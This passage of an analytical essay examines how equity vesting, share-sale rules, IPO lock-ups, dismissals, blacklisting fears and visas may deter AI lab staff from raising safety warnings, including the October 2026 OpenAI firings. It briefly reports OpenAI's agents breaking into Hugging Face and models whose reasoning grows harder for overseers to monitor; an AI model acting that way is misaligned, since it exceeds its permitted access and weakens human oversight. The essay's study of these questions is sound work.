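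Gantt points out that California's SB 53 bans contracts, as well as rules, that prevent protected disclosures. A lab therefore can't use an exit agreement to stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying report to the Attorney General. The act does not protect newspaper interviews, where a non-disparagement clause has most of its effect.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer joins a lab with an equity grant worth $5 million. The grant follows the vesting schedule in OpenAI's 2023 agreement, under which a quarter vests after one year and the rest vests in equal monthly parts over the next three years. If the unit price stays the same, after nineteen months she has about $2 million vested and $3 million unvested.

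| What happens | Terms like OpenAI's before May 2024 | Terms under which vested equity is always safe |
|---|---|---|
| She resigns, signs the release and stays quiet | Loses $3 million | Loses $3 million |
| She resigns and criticises the lab | Loses $3 million and risks the other $2 million, plus damages | Loses $3 million |
| The lab dismisses her without cause | Loses $3 million, and must sign the release to keep $2 million | Loses $3 million |
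| The lab dismisses her for breach of confidentiality | Loses $3 million and risks the other $2 million | Loses $3 million |
| She leaves after eleven months instead | Loses all $5 million | Loses all $5 million |

Protecting vested equity makes a large difference to someone who has already left. For someone still at the lab, the larger sum is the $3 million she hasn't earned yet, which a promise never to claw back vested units doesn't protect. She earns about $104,000 of equity each month she stays. If she thinks she has even a moderate chance of losing her job over a warning, the unvested units may deter her more than any clause in her exit paperwork.

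The vesting cliff encourages employees to delay leaving. An engineer who discovers a danger in her eleventh month can resign at once with nothing, or wait one more month and leave with $1.25 million. Some people leave before the cliff anyway, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. The lab has less hold over them because they have no vested units it could threaten to take away. One former OpenAI employee who left before his cliff reports that he was never under a non-disparagement agreement.

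### Can people who are already rich afford to speak?

One objection is that an engineer who has $2 million and can easily find another well-paid job can afford to risk some of the money. Kokotajlo gave up most of his family's wealth and told the forum that "we are doing fine". The former employee at METR had sold all of their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest, which also left OpenAI with no units to cancel.

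The usual reply is that the wealth is fragile because it is in one asset that is hard to sell. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement, holders could not transfer units without the company's consent. The same former employee would have sold sooner but could do so only intermittently, and OpenAI did not allow gifts of units to charity or to another employee. Conditions have since improved. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that former employees could join its share sales on equal terms. Still, until she sells, an engineer with $2 million in units and $300,000 in savings may be able to count on only the savings.

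Someone whose savings are concentrated in company equity also loses more money if their warning lowers the company's value. In April 2025, a former OpenAI employee named Markov joined other former staff in filing a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He told Fortune (2025) that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

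This second cost is probably small for most warnings. If the engineer's disclosure cut the lab's value by 2%, she would lose $40,000 on her vested units, compared with $2 million if the lab cancelled them. The loss becomes serious only when the disclosure could threaten the whole business, as a successful lawsuit might, but the most important warnings are also the most likely to do that.

The objection also assumes that people want the money for themselves. Someone who plans to donate most of her equity never has enough, because another million dollars could always fund more work. The former employee at METR had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. A person in that position might stay quiet for unselfish reasons, even if she already had plenty of money for herself.

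## Who decides when employees can sell their shares

OpenAI has promised never to take anyone's vested equity, but employees can't use that equity to pay their rent until they sell it. At a private company, management largely decides when they can sell. Business Insider reported that the documents Piper published in May 2024 let OpenAI claw back former employees' units and, "just as importantly", block them from selling.

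Holders have few ways round this. OpenAI had to consent to any transfer, so a holder couldn't simply find a buyer through a broker that deals in private companies' shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's staff had no public market for their shares either until November 2026.

### How a tender offer works

A company that wants to hold a tender offer finds one or more buyers, agrees on a price with them, and then gives eligible holders a limited time to accept or refuse, with no chance to bargain. OpenAI's December 2024 share sale to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is a good example because *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) gives most of the terms, which came from a source who knew the deal.

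The price of $210 a share matched the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round two months earlier, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have made its staff sell at a discount. It influenced the price more through timing. It had completed an earlier sale in February 2024 at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), and anyone who sold then missed the later rise. That sale had also come later than planned. It was still pending when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and some former employees stopped expecting it to happen, as Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

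OpenAI also decided who could take part. To join the December sale, people needed restricted stock units (promises of shares that vest over time) that the company had issued more than two years earlier. Only about 400 current and former employees qualified, at a time when the company employed more than 2,000 people. The invented engineer from the last section, nineteen months into her job, could not have sold anything, even if she got on well with her managers. She passed the one-year cliff and owns $2 million of equity, but the two-year rule makes her wait another five months to sell any of it, and longer if no sale is open then.

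Each person could sell up to $10 million of vested stock. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion, so there might not have been a buyer for the last $400 million. To handle a possible shortfall, OpenAI gave priority to current employees, who could all sell up to the $10 million limit, and guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, all the unsold stock would have belonged to former employees.

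Holders had until 24 December to choose. Anyone who missed the deadline had to wait for the next sale, whenever OpenAI arranged one.

Augment, a vendor in the market for private shares, argues that companies now treat these sales as a form of pay, and that the sales matter most when a competitor is trying to recruit a key engineer. Augment has a commercial interest in the subject, but its argument fits the December terms, which gave employees a reason to stay for two years and to still be on staff when the sale opened. Even without a threat from OpenAI, an employee who is counting on the next sale to buy a house has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the people who will write its rules.

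### OpenAI's treatment of former staff

Before June 2024, OpenAI made it harder for former employees to take part in its share sales and penalised those who had joined competitors, according to Goldman. These rules affected critics more than most people, even though they didn't mention criticism, because someone who warns about a lab often leaves it, and the employers most likely to want her are its rivals. Jan Leike, for example, went from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI could therefore disadvantage a critic without giving her criticism as the reason. It was more direct with the employee it shut out of future sales for refusing to sign the exit agreement.

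CNBC reported that in June 2024 OpenAI promised former staff the same terms as current staff for selling their shares. The December sale came much closer to this than the old rules had, but current staff still had priority if too many people wanted to sell.

A former employee with $2 million of eligible stock could be sure of selling all of it, while one with $8 million could be sure of selling only a quarter. OpenAI also seems to have dropped or softened its penalty for joining a competitor. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, appeared to meet the criteria for the sale. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were taking part.

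A former employee considering a public warning might still hesitate to rely on the new rules. OpenAI changed them with an announcement to staff, and it could presumably change them back the same way.

### Larger sales in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's next big sale made many more of its staff rich. In August, Fortune (2025) reported a plan to sell about $6 billion of shares to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer, at a valuation of $500 billion. By the time the sale closed in October, more than 600 current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to Allocations, which got the figures from Reuters.

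OpenAI had raised the limit to $30 million per person, and about 75 people reached it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, or a third of the total, while the others averaged roughly $8 million each. Several sellers also moved their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable giving accounts that bring an immediate tax deduction. OpenAI had earlier refused to let holders donate units to charity, so it seems to have relaxed that rule as well.

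In August 2026 current and former employees sold about $7 billion more in shares, at a valuation of $852 billion. This time OpenAI bought the shares itself, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. An outside investor wants a certain number of shares and has little reason to care who sells them. When the company is the buyer, it chooses the sellers and also pays them, so there is no outside buyer with an interest in letting a critic sell.

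These sales probably weaken the financial pressure on employees who have already sold shares. A researcher with $8 million in the bank can lose her job, and even the rest of her equity, without much hardship. But a newer colleague who has watched her cash out has a clearer idea of what he would risk by speaking out.

### What it costs to miss a sale

Suppose that the engineer leaves with her $2 million of vested units, publishes a warning, and finds that the lab won't let her sell for three years. She still owns every unit. A simple formula estimates what they are worth to her today:

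value today = V × s / (1 + r)^t

An employee might hold units worth $2 million on paper today, have to wait three years to sell them, and expect 80% of their value to survive until then. If she could have earned 15% a year by investing the money elsewhere, the units are worth $1.6 million divided by 1.15³, or about $1.05 million, to her now. Being unable to sell has cost her about $950,000, even though the lab has taken none of her units.

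The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A 15% return is high for money at little risk, and if she chose it partly because the lab's shares are risky, lowering s to 0.8 counts some of that risk twice. With r at 5%, her units are worth about $1.38 million and the loss is closer to $620,000. Her view of the lab's future matters more, as the table shows for a 15% return.

| What she expects to happen to the value of her units | s | Wait | Value today |
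|---|---|---|---|
| It falls by half | 0.5 | 3 years | $0.66 million |
| It falls by a fifth | 0.8 | 3 years | $1.05 million |
| It doesn't change | 1.0 | 3 years | $1.32 million |
| It rises by half | 1.5 | 3 years | $1.97 million |
| It rises fourfold | 4.0 | 20 months | $6.34 million |

If she thinks a warning carries a 20% chance of a three-year exclusion, her expected loss on the original assumptions is about $190,000. That is more than the $100,000 expected loss from a 5% chance that the lab would cancel all her units. Exclusion is the milder punishment, but she might reasonably think it more likely because a lab could impose it far more quietly.

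The last row of the table is close to what happened at OpenAI. The company's valuation rose nearly sixfold in twenty months, from $86 billion in February 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025. Each share must have gained less than that, because OpenAI issued new shares to investors during that time. But even a fourfold gain would have left a person who couldn't sell in the first round several million dollars better off than one who sold everything. On this evidence, former staff who missed the 2024 sale have little reason to complain.

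However, if OpenAI had let her sell in February 2024, she could still have kept her units and made the same gain. Nobody deciding whether to speak in early 2024 knew how the price would change. An employee who was sure it would multiply had little reason to fear missing a sale. People who work at a lab tend to be optimistic about it, so exclusion may have deterred fewer of them than the formula suggests. The threat of exclusion would have worked best on people who needed cash soon, such as someone about to give up a salary, and on people who doubted the company's prospects. People who think their lab is heading for a disaster have the most to warn about, and they are likely to be in the second group.

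### What a stock market listing changes

When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, holders can sell to anyone at the market price without management arranging a sale. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It priced the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 before losing some of the gain, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An employee who sold at the opening price got 34% more than the price Anthropic had agreed with its banks, whereas in a tender offer she would have had to take the agreed price.

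Most staff couldn't sell everything at once. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a listing, so that insiders don't flood the market. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual and letting existing shareholders sell in the offering. Anthropic did let them sell, but they supplied only 2.4% of the shares on offer. Most existing holders had to accept a lock-up of up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and the co-founders and largest holders had to accept one of up to a year.

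Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). They may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. If the engineer worked at Anthropic and the price held steady, she could have sold $200,000 of her $2 million on the first day and could sell another $700,000 a few months later. She would have to wait longer to sell the remaining $1.1 million.

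Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that former employees can also sell in the first release. Up to 316 million shares became eligible that day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price, or nearly four times as much as OpenAI's largest sale. A lock-up also gives a critic more certainty than a tender offer, because the company publishes the schedule in advance and it covers whole classes of holder. It would therefore be much harder to leave out one outspoken former researcher. By the formula above, a six-month wait with no fall in the share price would cost the engineer about $135,000, compared with $950,000 for the three-year exclusion.

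### Insider-trading rules

After the second release, most Anthropic employees will need a 10b5-1 plan, in which they commit in writing to the number of shares they will sell, the price and the date. They can set up a plan only during a five-day window around the quarterly results, according to Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff. US rules then require them to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic is making many employees wait 60. Someone who decides to sell just after one window closes could wait about five months for her money. Greenip told Business Insider that companies have generally applied such restrictions only to senior staff.

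The plans exist because US law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. Suppose an employee learns that a new model has failed a safety test so badly that the share price would fall if the public knew. She risks an insider-trading case if she sells before she warns anyone, but if she warns first, her own shares fall with everyone else's. An employee who set up a plan before she learned of the failure is better off, because her sales can usually still go ahead on the agreed dates.

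Anthropic's policy may also expose staff to more information worth warning about. Greenip thinks the plans will make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with employees, because employees can't immediately trade on what they hear.

### Wider legal protection

Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects employees of public companies and their contractors. It covers reports of suspected fraud against shareholders, or of breaches of the securities regulator's rules, made to a federal agency, Congress or the employee's own supervisor. Dodd-Frank, which offers rewards, already protected staff at private companies, but only if they reported to the regulator. The main gain for an Anthropic employee is therefore that the law now protects her when she tells her manager that the company is misleading investors.

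She still has to present a safety problem as a misleading statement to shareholders, but listing makes this easier because a public company has to publish far more about its business and risks. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility" and says its legal form requires it to weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. This language is probably too general to support a fraud claim. A specific false statement about how a model performed in testing would be a much stronger basis.

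Listing does nothing to protect the engineer's $3 million of unvested equity.

### Does a pending listing add pressure to stay quiet?

Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June 2026, so its staff spent nearly six months waiting for a large payout whose date they didn't know. The payout had grown with the company's valuation, which *Anthropic confidentially files to go public* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) put at $380 billion in February and $965 billion by the time of the filing. At the offer price in November, the valuation was about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that staff and others had yet to receive.

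A serious warning in those months could have delayed the listing. A six-month delay would have cost the engineer the same $135,000 as a six-month lock-up. She could have borne that, but every colleague with shares would also have lost money and might have blamed her. She would have had less legal protection than she has now, because Sarbanes-Oxley generally doesn't apply until a company's registration takes effect. Company lawyers often tell staff to avoid public comment before a listing, because the law restricts what a company may say to promote its shares. A warning about a dangerous model is unlikely to promote the shares, but few employees would want to argue that with the legal department.

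There is little evidence that this kept people quiet. Jacob Coxon resigned during the wait, and probably gave up his equity shortly before he could have sold some of it on the stock market. Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, and Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI development had to slow down. But all three were talking about the dangers of AI in general. It is much harder to know whether anyone withheld a specific test result until after the listing.

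Investors weren't easily frightened either. In October, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, prospective buyers still thought Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). The final price was lower, but most new listings had done badly that year, so safety fears may have had little to do with it. An employee who stayed quiet to protect the listing may have overestimated how much a warning could hurt it.

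If the prospect of a payout keeps people quiet, more Anthropic staff should speak up as the lock-ups end in the first half of 2027. OpenAI's employees will have to wait longer, and they still depend on sales that the company arranges. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, according to Allocations, but by October it had postponed its plans. Altman argued that going public now would be ill-advised.

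## Dismissal and the fear of being unemployable in a small industry

Even an employee who has sold all her shares can lose her job over a warning, and she may worry that no other lab will hire her. This fear combines three separate harms. The company may dismiss her, other employers may blacklist her, or, without any formal punishment, former colleagues may stop answering her messages and suggesting her for jobs.

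The reason for a dismissal is usually hard to prove. The best evidence of retaliation would be that the company kept other employees who had broken the same rule but had never criticised their employer. A dismissal soon after a warning is weaker evidence, because safety researchers handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders, and one could easily have really broken a rule in that time.

Blacklisting is harder to document than dismissal because employers rarely explain why they turned someone down. A withdrawn offer or a message between recruiters could prove a single case. To show a pattern, a researcher would have to compare how long it took people who warned to find similar work with how long it took equally skilled colleagues who left quietly at the same time. There is least evidence when professional contacts become distant. It is mostly the person's own impression, and people who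 change jobs lose touch with colleagues anyway.

Dismissal also stops an employee's equity from vesting and can cost a visa holder her right to stay in the country.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to a person who spoke to The Information. Aschenbrenner worked on a team dedicated to keeping AI safe for society. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. The Information did not specify what either man had allegedly leaked.

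Aschenbrenner disputes the charge. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his defence that he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claims that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking concerns about its security to the board. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds this claim credible.

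Other staff had similar worries. Some had raised them with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. They argued that foreign governments could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. OpenAI responds that it invests heavily in security.

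By his own account, Aschenbrenner gave a document to outsiders. The dispute is about whether it was sensitive, and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sharing it if he had never gone to the board. OpenAI's treatment of other people who shared similar documents might answer the second question, but only OpenAI has those records. The case still shows that even a small breach of the rules gives a company a defensible reason to dismiss an employee who warns.

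### The three dismissals of October 2026

The next major case began with an argument about how much of a model's thinking humans can read. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can read it to catch misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper, with Jasmine Wang as a co-author, arguing that labs should preserve this ability. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI.

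Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

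Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help it read the logs. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. On 1 October, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

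The researchers have described what OpenAI told each of them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
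| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove the access |

Wang adds that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and immediately told the executive, according to Financial Express. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company did not object to the access itself, so it remains unclear what Wang did wrong. In a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI put nothing in writing. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

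OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. In its statement of 9 October, it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter they had published. It later said that using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It has not publicly detailed the other reasons.

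The three don't fully agree on OpenAI's motive. Balesni wrote that he believed they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press (2026). According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he later said part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him because he had complained for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

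### Was it retaliation?

A lab could honestly regard this conduct as serious, because model designs are among its most valuable secrets. Even Anthropic, which has promised METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, tells its employees not to share model architectures with METR. Investigators also can't check a conversation that was automatically deleted, even if it was innocent.

OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of public criticism. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent to the company's safety oversight bodies, counts 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the summer's petition to slow AI development. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If the company wanted to punish employees for expressing alarm in public, it could have punished hundreds of others.

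But besides signing a petition, these three worked on the company's most sensitive safety problems, and two of them dealt closely with outsiders. By Korbak and Balesni's account, OpenAI's complaints about them concern those outside contacts. They also write in their letter that OpenAI was still developing internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was going on, so it is hard to say they broke a clear one. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

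OpenAI's refusal to give details proves little. Companies often keep personnel matters private, and thezvi points out that OpenAI had a particular reason for caution, because telling Aschenbrenner explicitly which action got him fired had made the company look worse.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have been looking for a real leaker and looked hardest at people known for talking to outsiders about safety. That would discourage warnings even if nobody at the company intended it to.

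Whether California's SB 53 would protect the researchers' conversations probably depends on whom they talked to. The act does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients, so talking to them would not be a protected disclosure under its new rules, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. Concerns raised with a manager might be protected if they were about a catastrophic danger as the act defines it.

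### What colleagues are said to fear

Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In their letter, he and the other two wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

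This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it under their own names. According to thezvi, OpenAI's current staff made no public comment on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, but they may also have trusted the company or followed legal advice.

An unclear rule can silence people more effectively than a strict one. An engineer could respond to a ban on using Signal for work at OpenAI by using Slack instead. If she knows that three respected colleagues talked to auditors in the wrong way, but not what they did wrong, her safest course is to avoid auditors. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

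*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what information the three people OpenAI had fired had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

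The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't keeping a close enough watch on its newest models during tests. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the release schedule. The problem described was that managers didn't act on the warning, and even a reporting channel that protected employees perfectly would not have fixed that.

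On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Staff who work with them will have an approved way to talk to outsiders, but the terms limit what a warning could achieve. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. The assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. All three dismissed researchers consider this a retreat from Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

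### Tracing leaks with ChatGPT

OpenAI had been using its own technology to look for leakers well before the Astra story. Its security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, according to AIWI, which dates the disclosure to February 2026. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with internal communications and identify which employees could see that information. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI used this tool against Korbak, Balesni or Wang.

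Such a tool can produce a list of people who could have leaked, but it can't show which of them did. Suppose that 40 employees had access to the facts in an article and one of them leaked. With no other evidence, each has a 2.5% chance of being the leaker. Now suppose that five of the 40 are known critics of the company, and that investigators think a critic is five times as likely to leak as anyone else. The chance for each critic is then

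5 / (5 × 5 + 35 × 1) = 8.3%

Each critic is now a much stronger suspect than her colleagues, but there is still a 92% chance that she is innocent. If the investigators examine only the critics' phones, any other rule breaches they find will also be the critics'. Even an employee who has never leaked anything therefore has a reason to avoid becoming known as a critic.

Alexander pointed out that complaining internally before going outside the company is risky, and the tool also adds to that risk. If an employee emails her manager about a failed safety test and an article about the test appears a month later, software can find her email in seconds, even if someone else spoke to the journalist.

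### Thirty cases from other industries

There are too few AI cases to work out how often warnings end careers, so researchers have studied whistleblowers in other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

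Many of the results are ranges because the facts of some cases are unclear. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes all the unclear ones.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
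| Career helped | 17–30% |

Careers suffered more often than unjust dismissal alone would explain, so some of the damage must have come in other ways, perhaps through resignation, a stalled career or trouble finding the next job. Social pressure was also a common deterrent. Beri and Baker found it in at least 47% of cases, slightly more than the 43% in which they could confirm a fear of retaliation.

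The 57–67% retaliation rate in Beri and Baker's sample is not a reliable estimate of an AI researcher's risk. They acknowledge that the sample contains only successful warnings and leans towards famous ones. Retaliation can itself make a case famous, because the press is more likely to cover an engineer who was sacked and sued than one whose manager fixed the fault.

Studying only famous cases can greatly overstate how often employers retaliate, if people who are punished for warning are more likely to become famous. Suppose 1,000 people warn and their employers punish 100 of them. If one in ten of the punished becomes famous, but only one in a hundred of the others does, the famous group will contain ten people who were punished and nine who weren't. A study of only the famous cases would find a retaliation rate of 53%, when the true rate was 10%.

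The bias could also run the other way, because an employer may punish someone so quickly that her warning never succeeds and nobody puts her on a list. Fame probably also inflates the share of careers that benefited. Beri and Baker's example is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after exposing a polluting utility and is still a clean-water activist. Unlike most people who report a safety problem, she became the subject of a film.

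AI staff also differ from the people in the sample. Half of the organisations whose size Beri and Baker could find or estimate had more than about 38,000 employees, so the typical whistleblower was leaving a very large employer in an ordinary industry. An AI researcher may be giving up far more money, and Beri and Baker expect the social consequences to be severe because the field is so tight-knit, but she may find it much easier to get another job.

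### Where people who warned worked next

The later careers of named AI and technology workers are a more direct test of blacklisting. AIWI followed six: Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Shane Jones of Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability. One still works for the company he warned about. By elimination this must be Jones, who reported that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual images. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but can't find work. AIWI's summary gives no outcome for the sixth.

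Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic after criticising OpenAI's priorities. Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after backing Jacob Coxon's warning. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name, and AIWI still lists him at Google DeepMind. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm.

| What happened next | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier lab hired them | Leike | 1 |
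| They kept their job | Hubinger, Nanda, Jones | 3 |
| They founded an organisation or firm | Aschenbrenner and three of AIWI's six | 4 |
| They couldn't find work | Krupski | 1 |

The table gives little support to the idea that a warning makes someone unemployable, but it covers only nine people, all well known. Founding an organisation is also hard to interpret, because some founders may have turned down good offers while others may have had none. It is too early to judge the job prospects of the three researchers dismissed in October, or of Coxon, who left Anthropic in September.

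More importantly, nobody in the table was dismissed by one frontier lab and then hired by another, since Leike resigned. A rival might be nervous about hiring someone whose last employer accused her of leaking. OpenAI's public reference to a breach of trust could be especially harmful because it is too vague for a future employer to check or for the researchers to disprove.

Neither AIWI's summary nor the Journal's account of the October dismissals describes a frontier lab refusing to hire someone because of a warning. Krupski's unemployment comes closest to blacklisting, but his case involved Tesla, a carmaker, and AIWI doesn't report that any employer turned him down for that reason. Labs may still do this without it being reported, since rejected applicants may not know why they were turned down and may have good reason not to publicize it.

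### Scarce researchers, few employers

Labs compete fiercely for the best people. Altman claimed that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and OpenAI has itself recruited a prominent AI researcher from Meta (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). This competition makes a blacklist hard to maintain, because any lab that ignores it can hire excellent researchers its rivals have rejected.

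There are very few frontier labs, so a few refusals can shut someone out, even if the labs don't coordinate. If each of n employers independently refuses to hire that person with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ.

| Chance that any one employer refuses | 2 possible employers | 4 possible employers | 40 possible employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 0.01% |

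An accountant with 40 possible employers can find work despite a bad reputation with most of them, but a researcher with four can't be as confident of that. If she has safety objections to two of the four, she may have only two options. The formula also makes her position look better than it is, because it treats the labs' decisions as independent when they all read the same news about her dismissal. In the extreme case where they all react in the same way, the chance that every lab refuses her is p, the same as the chance that any one lab does.

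The scarcity of talent also protects some people much more than others. A researcher who could command a $100 million bonus can expect some lab to hire them even after they have publicly criticized another. A junior evaluator is easier to replace, and a lab with two good candidates may quietly prefer the one who has not spoken out.

Safety researchers can also work outside the labs, where all three dismissed researchers have experience or contacts. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Korbak worked closely with METR. But assessors such as Apollo and METR depend on labs for access to unreleased models, so they might hesitate to hire someone a lab distrusts, even if nobody at the lab asks them not to.

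In the one recent test of this fear, suspicion of leaking did not make Greenblatt unemployable. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators named him as the suspected leaker. METR hired him anyway, and OpenAI still signed its November agreement with METR.

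## How visa dependence raises the cost of losing a job

Visa dependence means that an employee's right to live in the US depends on working for a company that sponsors her. If she loses her job at a lab over a warning, she usually has 60 days to find another sponsor before she and her family may have to leave the country. A US citizen who lost her job the same way could take six months to find the next one, if she has the savings.

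There is no publicly documented case of an AI lab employee withholding a warning because of their visa. The argument that this happens is an inference from the immigration rules and from how foreign workers behave elsewhere.

### Sponsorship and the 60 days

The H-1B visa is for jobs that need specialised knowledge, and technology companies rely on it heavily. A worker can't apply for one herself. Most employers must first enter her in an annual lottery for 85,000 new visas (Kraus, 2025, *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*). If she is selected, the employer petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to let her work for it, typically for three years. A renewal can extend this to the usual limit of six years. She doesn't normally have to enter the lottery again if she changes employers.

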